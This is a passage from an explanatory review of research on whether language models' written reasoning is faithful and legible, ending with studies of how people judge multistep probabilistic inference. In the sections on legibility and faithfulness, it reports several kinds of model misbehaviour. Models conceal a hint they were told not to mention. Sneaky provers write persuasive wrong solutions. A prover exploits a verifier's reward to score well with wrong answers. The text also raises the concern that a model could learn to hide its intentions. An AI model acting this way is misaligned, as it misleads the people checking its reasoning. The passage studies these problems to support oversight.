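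The design also makes any decay hard to interpret. If an error at step 7 has little effect, step 7 may be unimportant, or steps 1 to 6 may already have contained enough to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing the faulty step while keeping the later ones. The last line of the clinic chain, "That is 17%", would probably score low in their test because the model could do the division itself once it had 80 and 476, but the line would still be a true part of the calculation.

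The most surprising result is Gemma's on the logic task, where it got 99% of the answers right and errors in its chain *increased* its margin by about half. Ye and colleagues infer that its answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. The form of the errors could also be the cause. In the paper's example, the researchers changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The extra "no" might push a model towards answering "false", which is the right answer to the sample question.

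The bracket task shows how easily a probe's results can be misread. A probe predicted the number of open brackets from Gemma's internal state with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma got none of the answers right. The researchers take this to mean that the model represented the structure of the problem but didn't use it. But the task was to say which kind of bracket should come next, and the number of open brackets doesn't determine that, so the probe found relevant information but not the answer. It's also unclear how Gemma got a loss of 12.5 on this task, since the researchers say they included only examples that the model had answered correctly.

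### Putting the internal state into words

Probes usually return a label or a number. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, instead used words to describe how the internal state develops. Their system, VERITAS, works in three stages:

1. For each layer of the model, it estimates how a change in the internal state would affect the words that the model produces later. This connects each state with the words it makes more likely.
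2. It takes pairs of chains that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, and finds the words that best separate them. It does this at each layer and for each fifth of the chain.
3. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the internal states match these words and how the match changes. A simple classifier then labels the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

In one test set, faithful chains matched words such as "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess" more strongly than unfaithful ones did. Across several sets, the states associated with unfaithful chains stopped matching words about the context early on and matched words about explaining and reporting instead.

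The researchers compared VERITAS with other methods on five sets of labelled chains. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful chains that a method labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. These are averages over the five sets:

| Method | Using Qwen3 4B | Using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | 60.7% | 56.4% |
| Language model reading the text | 57.5% | 50.2% |
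| Probe at the end of the chain | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| VERITAS | 74.9% | 73.7% |

VERITAS did better than the alternatives, but the language models that read the text were small, with 7 and 8 billion weights. On the BonaFide set, a chain counts as faithful if it admits relying on a misleading hint, and a reader can often see directly whether it does. The two language models scored only 58% and 43%, so a stronger reader might have closed much of the gap with VERITAS.

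A more basic problem is that VERITAS examines models that didn't write most of the chains. Wang and colleagues fed the finished texts to Qwen and Llama and recorded those models' internal states. Other models wrote most of the texts, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal states are not public. The method may well detect features of unfaithful writing, but for these chains it can't reveal the process that produced the answer.

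The labels have a similar limitation because, for four of the five sets, they come from human experts, who also could not have looked inside GPT-4o mini or Gemini. When the researchers trained the system on one of these sets and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88–90% of its accuracy. A fall from 72% to 65%, for example, would keep about 90% of the accuracy but remove about a third of the advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

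### Measuring faithfulness and efficiency together

A step can be a genuine part of the model's reasoning and still contribute nothing to the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures these two properties separately. A language model first lists the earlier steps needed to justify each step. In the clinic chain, step 3 needs steps 1 and 2, while step 4 needs only step 3. The paper then compares the tested model's predictions for a step when that model is given all the earlier steps, only the needed ones, or only the question.

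The difference between the first two situations, D₁, is dependence that the written logic doesn't account for. The difference between the last two, D₂, is dependence that it does account for. Adding these up over the chain gives:

unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

If hiding steps 1 and 2 but not step 3 made the model less likely to write 17%, D₁ for step 4 would be positive. This might mean the model was using something the text didn't present as a reason. It might also be harmless, because earlier steps help a model predict the wording and layout of the next step as well as its content.

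Inefficiency is the share of the total dependence that belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer, either directly or through other steps. If the clinic chain had also included an unused calculation of how many visitors would test negative, that step would count as inefficient but could still be faithful.

To test the unfaithfulness score, Liu and colleagues told the models that an expert had endorsed the answer each model had already given, and instructed them not to mention this. For the largest of the five models, Qwen3 30B, unfaithfulness at the answer itself rose, as it should, from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. But an answer with a score of 5% still looks almost completely faithful, even though the model had a hint it was told not to mention. The score seems better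 suited to comparing large groups of answers than to identifying individual unfaithful ones.

The changes may be small partly because the formula measures dependence on earlier *steps*, given the question. A hint in the question can affect the answer without passing through any of the steps.

The inefficiency results were clearer. For the same model, between 31% and 55% of the dependence came from steps that did not lead to the answer. In eight of ten combinations of model and question set, removing such steps and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Instructions to avoid redundant reasoning reduced inefficiency on the easier mathematics problems from 36% to 18%.

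Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently linked to whether the answer was correct, though higher unfaithfulness at the answer correlated with greater uncertainty about the answer in all five models (0.33 to 0.80). The scores depend on a capable language model to judge which steps support which, but Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they used different models for this.

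### Whether the tests agree

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines how much these tests agree when researchers train a model to improve its score on one of them, and recommends using several. It doesn't try to validate the tests, because nobody can observe a language model's reasoning directly.

Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they check different claims, and a text could pass any one of them and fail the others. Suppose a model writes that it was unsure until it saw the positive test result, then worked out 17% by counting people. Tracking the probability of the answer checks the claim that the model was unsure. Editing the count checks whether the answer depended on the written calculation. Changing the test result to negative checks whether the evidence mattered.

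Similar tests give similar results. Cutting the chain short and inserting errors put Lanham and colleagues' eight sets of questions in almost the same order, with only two neighbouring sets swapped. Tests that differ more agree much less. Across the 16 combinations of model and question set that Tutek and colleagues tested, the percentage of answers changed by unlearning has a correlation of only about 0.4 with the percentage changed by inserting errors. For Microsoft's Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, unlearning changed the answer for 22% of the chains, the lowest figure for any combination, while inserting errors changed it for 50%, one of the highest.

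The same edit can support different conclusions. Lanham and colleagues used long rows of dots to test whether extra computation improved accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. This tests whether the model needed the text, so a true but redundant chain would fail.

The widest disagreement is between tests of whether the chain influences the answer and tests of whether it mentions a cue. On BonaFide, where the labels depend on whether the chain admits the hint, Wang and colleagues found that cutting the chain short identified faithful chains with a balanced accuracy of only 54% using Qwen and 52% using Llama. Guessing would score 50%. The two kinds of test can disagree because, as the cue tests showed, a chain can influence the answer without mentioning the cue.

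## Training models to write reasoning that people can follow

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning without trying to change it, but developers can also train the model to write differently, for example by rewarding chains of thought that are easy to follow. A model trained this way might get fewer answers right, or readers might learn less from its text about how it reached them. Training a model to pass one test of faithfulness might also make it do worse on another.

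### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Training a model only to get right answers can make its reasoning harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model this way on grade-school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

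To avoid this, they trained two models against each other. The "prover" writes solutions. The "verifier", which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation, reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover's instructions give it either a helpful role or a sneaky one. Training then goes in rounds:

1. The researchers train a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the original prover and from every earlier round.
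2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon and costs $50 a gallon. A sneaky solution sets up every step correctly but miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This raises the number of gallons from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. A verifier has to learn to catch mistakes like this, so it can't accept a solution just because it looks tidy.

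The sneaky role matters because a reward for convincing the verifier is easy to exploit. When the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score, it learned to get high scores with wrong answers. The verifier's size matters too. A verifier ten times smaller than the one in the main experiment made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

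### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues then tested the solutions on people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgements on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The contractors were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for right answers than with the original model's. The drop was largest on problems that the trained model often got wrong, where people most need to be able to check it.

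Prover-verifier training reversed this. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with the original model, although the prover now solved many more problems. This is good evidence of intelligibility, because the contractors had to use the solutions to make judgements that could be wrong. But it covers only hurried checks of simple maths.

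The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, so the same training could produce a model that is good at misleading hurried readers. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, at 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", but suggest it might be avoided if one model solved the problem in whatever way works best and another made the solution readable.

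Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them, without changing the answer:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison may overstate the translator's advantage, because Kim and Lee's version of ordinary prover-verifier training had the model write its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge could be a main cause of its low score. They found that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test them on people.

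Both methods need problems with known answers, which are hard to get for probabilities. If a patient with a 17% chance of infection turns out to be infected, that doesn't make the 17% wrong. Researchers would have to train models on problems where a program can calculate the exact posterior, such as those in BLInD.

### Chains that help other models

Testing explanations on people is slow, so many researchers test them on other models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures legibility by giving a model an unfinished solution, without the problem, and having it predict the final answer. If the solution gives the cost of some tickets as $36 and breaks off at "Sam's change is 50 −", the model should predict $14.

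Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (earlier titled *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*), use a similar measure called transfer utility. They give two weak models a problem and the beginning of a stronger model's chain of thought, then let them finish. They repeat this with longer and longer beginnings and average the weak models' accuracy. If the weak models got 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% right at four points along the chain, its score would be 50%. The researchers compared over 84,000 chains from 12 open-weight models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. These are six of the 12:

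| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility, and report a correlation of −0.39. The overall ranking of the 12 models supports this more weakly, with a correlation of about −0.17, and two of the four most accurate models are also among the three most helpful. Because the models differ in many respects, the comparison can't show that making a model more accurate makes its chains less helpful.

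A chain might also help just by containing the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models partial chains for competition maths problems. When the models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the chain had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before the chain stated the answer, so a partial chain can also help a model to reason. On general-knowledge questions, the weaker models were often correct before the answer appeared in the chain, even if they had to answer immediately. Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to what the models already knew.

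Roytburg and colleagues let their weak models continue reasoning. The ranking stayed similar when they used only the text before the correct answer first appeared, so their measure seems to capture more than copying the answer.

### Chains that people find readable

Text that helps a model can still be hard for a person to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text for questions about which events in someone's life overlapped in time. One was DeepSeek-R1's raw chain of thought. Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote summaries and explanations of these chains, and an algorithm produced a fourth version by picking out the relevant facts. The researchers trained four small models on each kind of text and had 100 people rate them, with each person seeing only one kind. The ratings go from 1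 to 5:

| | Raw chain | Summary | Explanation | Algorithm's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The raw chains were the best training material for three of the four models but got the worst ratings from people. The algorithm's version got the best ratings but some of the worst training results. These results don't show that unreadable text is better for training, because the models may have benefited from the extra content in the raw chains. Those chains were often very long, while GPT-4o mini had to keep its summaries under 100 words.

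DeepSeek-R1 came third for transfer utility, so its reasoning chains are relatively useful to weak models, even though people find them tiring to read. Chains from high-ranking models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 typically had around 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and were often repetitive.

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) reports a more encouraging result: people tended to rank a reasoning chain higher if it led different models to the same answer. That answer can be wrong, so a persuasive but mistaken argument could do well on both measures. The prover-verifier experiment is better evidence that legibility to models can carry over to people, because its verifier and its contractors both had to find wrong solutions. Researchers could easily test transfer utility in a similar way, by giving people half of a chain and asking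 them to finish the problem.

### Readable but not faithful

None of these experiments measured whether more readable chains were less faithful. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if it can be verified, regardless of how the prover reached it. A model could therefore guess 17% for the patient at the clinic, write a perfect calculation afterwards, and get full marks for legibility.

Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, meaning only that it keeps the solver's final answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. This is a weak standard, because the translator could replace every step of the solver's reasoning and still get the same score.

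Training for readability could also make a chain of thought less faithful. Suppose readers give lower marks to chains that mention a professor's opinion. The model could raise its marks equally well by ignoring the opinion or by using it without mentioning it. Kirchner and colleagues raise a related worry, that pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions, but their experiments don't test this.

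Readability and faithfulness don't always conflict. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* gives an example from a model trained to score higher on tests of faithfulness. The model had to choose which of four options would be good for someone's health, given that rest is healthy. Before training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that spas might not improve health in general. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which fits the stated fact. The new text is easier to follow and agrees better with the answer, but this is a single example and the researchers didn't ask readers about it.

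### When tests of faithfulness conflict

The same study examined whether improving one kind of faithfulness harms another. The researchers used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains and scored them with one test, such as inserting an error or unlearning a step. They then trained the model either to copy the best-scoring chain or to prefer it to the worst-scoring one, and measured the result with the other tests.

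| Trained on | Measured with | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning steps | Tests based on the text | 47 of 55 |
| One edit to the chain | Unlearning steps | 40 of 48 |
| One edit to the chain | A different edit | 96 of 144 |

Most changes were improvements, but the average gain was small, at 0.02 or less on scales with a maximum of 1. The researchers recommend unlearning as a training target because its benefits carried over most consistently.

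The clearest conflict was between inserting errors and paraphrasing. A model should change its answer after an inserted error but not after a paraphrase, so a model that became more sensitive to every change in the text would handle inserted errors better and paraphrases worse.

Training on inserted errors lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This is weak evidence of a real conflict, because chance alone would produce at least 8 falls about 19% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. The conflict makes sense in principle, but the study doesn't establish how common it is.

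Training for faithfulness did not appear to reduce accuracy. On the science questions, accuracy rose in every case, by an average of 6% to 8% depending on the training method. On the logic questions, it hardly changed on average. But the study left out cue tests, because their results depend heavily on what counts as mentioning the cue. A model could therefore do well on every test in the study and still fail to mention a cue that influenced its answer.

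### Train the chain or summarize it?

Some researchers would leave the chain of thought as it is and write a separate text for readers. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using chains only to improve performance and developing explanations for users independently. Kirchner and colleagues also think that translating a finished chain might be better than training the chain to be legible. Translation would avoid the loss of accuracy from legibility training and reduce the incentive to hide anything in the chain.

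Training a model for right answers still affects its chain of reasoning, even when nobody trains the chain for readability. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, this training made the solutions unintelligible. A separate summary doesn't solve this problem, because whoever checks the summary still has to understand the chain.

The alternative is to train models to write reasoning chains that can be checked. Roytburg and colleagues suggest adding legibility to the reward, and argue that the apparent conflict with accuracy may exist only because developers haven't tried to optimize both. They also had weak models flag chains they thought were wrong. On maths problems, these flags were much more reliable for chains from models with high transfer utility (a correlation of about 0.9). On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once they accounted for length, probably because the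 weak models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

The same limit would apply to a written explanation of a probability, because clearer reasoning wouldn't help a patient tell whether the test really detects 80% of infections.

A separate summary can be short and suit a particular reader, and participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found summaries much easier to follow than raw chains. But the chain may not reflect the model's computation, and the summary may not reflect the chain. The prompt for GPT-4o mini's explanations shows how a summary could differ from the chain. It included DeepSeek-R1's chain and answer, included the statement "You have answered the question correctly", and asked for the reasoning behind "your answer". GPT-4o mini was therefore explaining another model's reasoning as if it were its own, after being told that the answer was right.

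Suppose a raw chain uses a 10% prior for the patient at the clinic because a professor suspects an infection. It then mentions the clinic's usual 1%, includes doubts about which prior to use, and returns to 10%. A summary might read, "With a prior of 10%, the positive test makes infection 69% likely." The summary is easy to read and its arithmetic is right, but it omits the professor's suspicion and the doubts about the prior, the parts that would make a doctor question the result.

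Someone who can see both texts can catch this, but users often see only a summary instead of the raw chain. Bhambri and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its GPT-OSS models for this practice. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison because developers gave outsiders only summaries of those models' reasoning.

For most readers, a summary is probably the better choice, as long as somebody independent can compare it with the raw chain. A program could easily do part of this comparison for probabilities by extracting the prior, the likelihood ratios and the posterior from both texts and flagging any differences. In the example above, it would find none, because both texts use 10% and 69%. A person or another model would still have to notice that the summary doesn't say where the 10% came from.

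## How people judge conclusions that rest on several uncertain steps

A summary of a chain of thought usually has fewer steps than the chain itself, which can affect how likely the conclusion seems. A short text can contain more inferential steps than a long one. Experiments since the early 1970s have found that people overestimate how likely some conclusions that rest on several steps are, and underestimate others.

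### How evidence weakens along a chain

Suppose a meeting has a 50% chance of taking place today, and a colleague reports that the light in Ana's office is on. His reports are right 80% of the time, whether the light is on or off. The light is on 80% of the time when Ana is in and 20% of the time when she is out. Ana is in on 80% of days with a meeting and 20% of days without one.

| Claim | Links from the report | Probability | Weight of evidence (decibans) |
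|---|---|---|---|
| The light is on | 1 | 80% | 6.0 |
| Ana is in | 2 | 68% | 3.3 |
| The meeting is on | 3 | 61% | 1.9 |

Ana could be in with the light on or off, so the 68% is the sum of both cases, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. The same calculation for the meeting gives 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 0.61. Each link reduces the distance from 50% by two-fifths, from 30 points to 18 and then to about 11. Further links would bring the probability closer to 50%, but never below it.

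Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, give the general formula, which they developed for the US Army. With evidence D, a claim H, and two intermediate steps A and B, it is:

P(D | H) = Σ P(A | H) × P(B | A) × P(D | B)

The sum covers every combination of states of A and B, including the unlikely ones. The formula assumes that each step depends only on the one next to it, so the colleague's report depends on the light and not directly on Ana.

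Johnson and Halpin add that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. This is true of the weight that the evidence adds, but not of the final probability. If the meeting had already been 95% likely before the report, it would be even more likely afterwards, even though each link is only 80% reliable.

An unreliable link takes more away from strong evidence than from weak evidence. If a source is right 90% of the time, evidence from it with a likelihood ratio of 3 falls to 2.3, a loss of about 1 deciban. Evidence with a ratio of 19 falls to 6.1, a loss of about 5 decibans. Even perfect evidence from this source could not have a ratio above 9, because the source is wrong one time in ten.

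Premises that must all hold combine differently. If a plan needs ten things to go right, and each has an independent 90% chance, it has a 35% chance of success. A chain of evidence with ten 90% links would raise a claim from 50% to about 55%. A single failure ruins the plan, but a broken link only makes the evidence worthless and returns the claim to its prior. Two failures in the chain can also cancel out, as when the colleague is wrong about the light but Ana is sitting in the dark.

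Arguments can also fall between these cases. If ten premises together prove a conclusion, 35% is the chance that the proof is sound. The conclusion may be more likely than that, because it could be true for some other reason.

### Treating the likeliest state as certain

People who hear the colleague's report might reason that the light is probably on, so Ana is probably in, so the meeting is probably on. If they treat the most likely state as a fact at each stage, they account for the uncertainty in only the last link and get 80% instead of 61%. They would get 80% no matter how many links there were.

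Psychologists use the term "best-guess strategy" for treating the most likely conclusion of one step as certain in the next. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) is about this strategy. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), a review, reports that laboratory studies of multistage inference consistently found people's answers more extreme than Bayes' rule implies, and attributes this to the best-guess strategy. In the review's example, a doctor taps a patient's chest, infers the condition of the lungs from the sound, and then infers a disease from the condition of the lungs. She makes the best-guess error if she forgets that she could have misjudged the sound.

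An estimate that is too extreme can be too low as well as too high. In the clinic network, a positive test raises the probability of infection to 17% and the probability of fever to 18.4%. The patient is still probably not infected, and someone who treated this as certain would put the probability of fever at 10%, as if the test had ruled out infection. After two independent positive tests, the probability of infection is 80%, and the same strategy would put the probability of fever at 60% instead of the correct 50%.

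Johnson and Halpin describe an experiment in which 18 enlisted men solved 24 problems about an unidentified army division, which was equally likely to be any of three types. Some problems gave information about the division itself. Others gave information about a battalion or a company, so the men had to reason through one or two intermediate steps using the probabilities provided. The more intermediate steps there were, the more extreme the men's estimates became compared with the correct ones. This is direct evidence, though from a small group, that people underestimate how much intermediate steps weaken a conclusion.

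In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974), people were too cautious about some conclusions and too confident about others. Twenty-two soldiers trained to interpret images read descriptions of two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. They had to assume that the experimenter had drawn five balls from one of the urns and shown them to an agent, who reported their colours. Some agents lied about a known share of the balls. The soldiers had to choose the likelier urn and give the odds in its favour. They chose the wrong urn only once in 1,320 problems. Their odds were usually too low, but they rose relative to the correct odds as the agents became less reliable, and were generally too high for the least reliable agent.

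All but one of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed described the same rule. They took the odds for a single ball, multiplied them by the difference between the numbers of red and blue balls, and then multiplied by the agent's reliability. Suppose that one urn is 75% red, the other is 75% blue, and the agent reports four red balls and one blue:

| Agent's reliability | Correct odds | Odds by the soldiers' rule |
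|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 12.7 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 80% | 6.4 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 70% | 3.4 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.8 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

The rule is too cautious when the source is reliable and too confident when the source is unreliable. An agent who was right only half the time would provide no information, but the rule would still give 4.5 to 1.

The soldiers' answers had an average correlation of 0.31 with the correct odds and 0.65 with this rule. The correlation rose to 0.80 for a variant that multiplied each soldier's own odds for a perfectly reliable agent by the reliability, but the comparison is unfair because the variant used the soldier's own answers.

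Johnson's results also suggest why researchers had found people too cautious when reasoning from evidence in one step but too extreme when reasoning in several. The soldiers adjusted their odds too little, both upward for strong evidence and downward for an unreliable source. Extra steps weaken the evidence, so they make overconfidence more likely, but people can still be too cautious when a short chain starts from very strong evidence.

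Earlier experiments fit this account. Johnson cites work by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts, who flashed information on a screen so briefly that people could not be sure what they had seen. Their answers were too extreme, especially when the information would have been strong evidence if seen clearly. The researchers thought people didn't realize that uncertainty about what they had seen should weaken strong evidence more than weak evidence.

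### Compound events and stories

People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet has a 48% chance of winning and the single draw has a 50% chance. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed such errors to "anchoring", which here means that people start from the 90% chance of each draw and don't adjust it down enough.

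Adding a detail can even make an event seem *more* likely. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. About 85% of the people in one version of their experiment thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the first description can't be more likely than the second.

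Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to a written explanation. They asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would also break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the sequence easier to imagine, even though it was one more thing that had to happen. In a related problem, participants made this kind of error much less often when they were asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

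Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) tested how stories affect mock jurors. All the jurors read the same evidence about a murder, but in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's followed the order of the witnesses, 78% voted to convict. When the researchers swapped the two orders, 31% did. The jurors may have better understood the side with a clear story, but the order of the evidence should not have changed its weight.

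QIQ, the 1990 program that explained Harry's sneeze, guarded against the pull of a good story by printing each story's share of the probability.

### When a mechanism makes a relation seem weaker

In the studies so far, people mostly underestimated how much an extra step lowers the probability of a conclusion. Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Interpolating causal mechanisms*. In seven experiments, people saw data about a cause and its effect and then judged how likely the cause was to produce the effect. Some learned that the cause acted directly, while others learned that it acted through an intermediate variable. Both groups saw the same data, but those who knew about the intermediate variable gave lower probabilities. The researchers call this "the paradox of knowing more".

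Suppose that 68% of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 32% of those who don't, and that researchers later find that the drug works by blocking an enzyme. The recovery rate is still 68%, because the patients' results already included the enzyme's effect. The links from drug to enzyme and from enzyme to recovery must therefore be *stronger* than the overall relation. If both are equally reliable, each must hold 80% of the time, as in the first two links from the colleague's report to Ana.

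Stephan and colleagues suggest that people confuse discovering a mechanism that was always there with adding a new part to a simpler system. Someone who assumed that each of the two links was only 68% reliable would put the chance of recovery at 56%. That would be right if an engineer had replaced a single 68% connection in a machine with two such connections in a row, but it is wrong for the drug, which worked through both links all along.

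The army experiments differed from the experiments on mechanisms in what people already knew. The soldiers knew the probabilities of the separate links and had to combine them, and they allowed too little for the weakening across links. People in the experiments on mechanisms had data on the whole relation, which already included any weakening, but they allowed for it again. Readers of the sentence "the drug blocks an enzyme, which helps patients recover" may therefore need to discount the 68% or leave it unchanged, depending on whether it came from multiplying links or from counting patients.

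A mechanism doesn't always weaken belief. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001) describe experiments by Barbara Koslowski in which people rated the same statistical relation as stronger when it was more plausible. One plausible relation was that patients recovered more often when a hospital allowed longer visiting hours. They also cite experiments by Ahn and others, in which people assessing a causal relation preferred information about mechanisms to statistics on how often the cause and effect occurred together.

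These findings can be reconciled if a mechanism affects two different judgements. It can convince a sceptical reader that a relation is causal rather than a coincidence, and this increase in belief may be justified. For a reader who already accepts the relation, the mechanism only adds steps, and the discount that Stephan and colleagues found is a mistake. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, the same sentence about a mechanism should raise sceptics' estimates and lower those of readers who already accept the relation.

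The kind of step may also matter. Nagel and Stephan, in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, found that people often stop tracing an effect back to its original cause when the intermediate step is someone's deliberate action. Suppose that red flowers grow taller than white ones because gardeners like them and water them more. People may then attribute the extra height to the gardeners rather than to the colour, although the colour still makes a difference.

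The weakening effect has less independent support than the best-guess error, which several research groups reported in the 1970s. All seven experiments on the weakening effect come from one paper. In *Causal scope and causal strength*, Stephan and Waldmann found that people judged the link between a cause and an effect to be weaker when the cause could also produce other effects. This also shows that extra structure can lower an estimate, but it is not a replication, because the extra effects were alternatives to the effect being judged rather than steps leading to it.

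### Does splitting a claim into stages push its probability too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, argues that people can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki page on the argument, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

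The probability that several things all happen is always the probability of the first, times the probability of the second *given the first*, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Multiplying is a mistake only if the probabilities are not conditional in this way.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a candidate has a 25% chance of being strong and a 75% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 35% chance. The chance of passing any single stage, taken on its own, is 50%.

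| Stage | Chance of passing, given all earlier stages | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% |
| 3 | 78% | 25% |
| 4 | 87% | 21% |
| 5 | 92% | 20% |
| 6 | 94% | 19% |

The right answer is about 19%, nearly twelve times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% at every stage. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the later stages lower the overall probability very little. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 86%. The example shows that six separate judgements of 50% are not a good reason for a forecast of 2%, but it doesn't show that 2% was a bad forecast in August 2015. According to the wiki page, a low probability may have been reasonable then.

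Yudkowsky gives two other reasons why stage-by-stage estimates come out too low. One is that a stage may be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates. If a candidate has a 60% chance of avoiding a fight and a 50% chance of winning one if it happens, the candidate has an 80% chance of passing that stage, not 50%.

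The other is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If ten independent steps each have a 99% chance of success, they all succeed 90% of the time. Someone who writes 90% for each step because 99% sounds overconfident gets 35%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that lists of alternatives have the reverse problem. If a project could be late for any of ten independent reasons, each with a 2% chance, a delay is 18% likely. Rounding each chance up to 10% makes it 65% likely.

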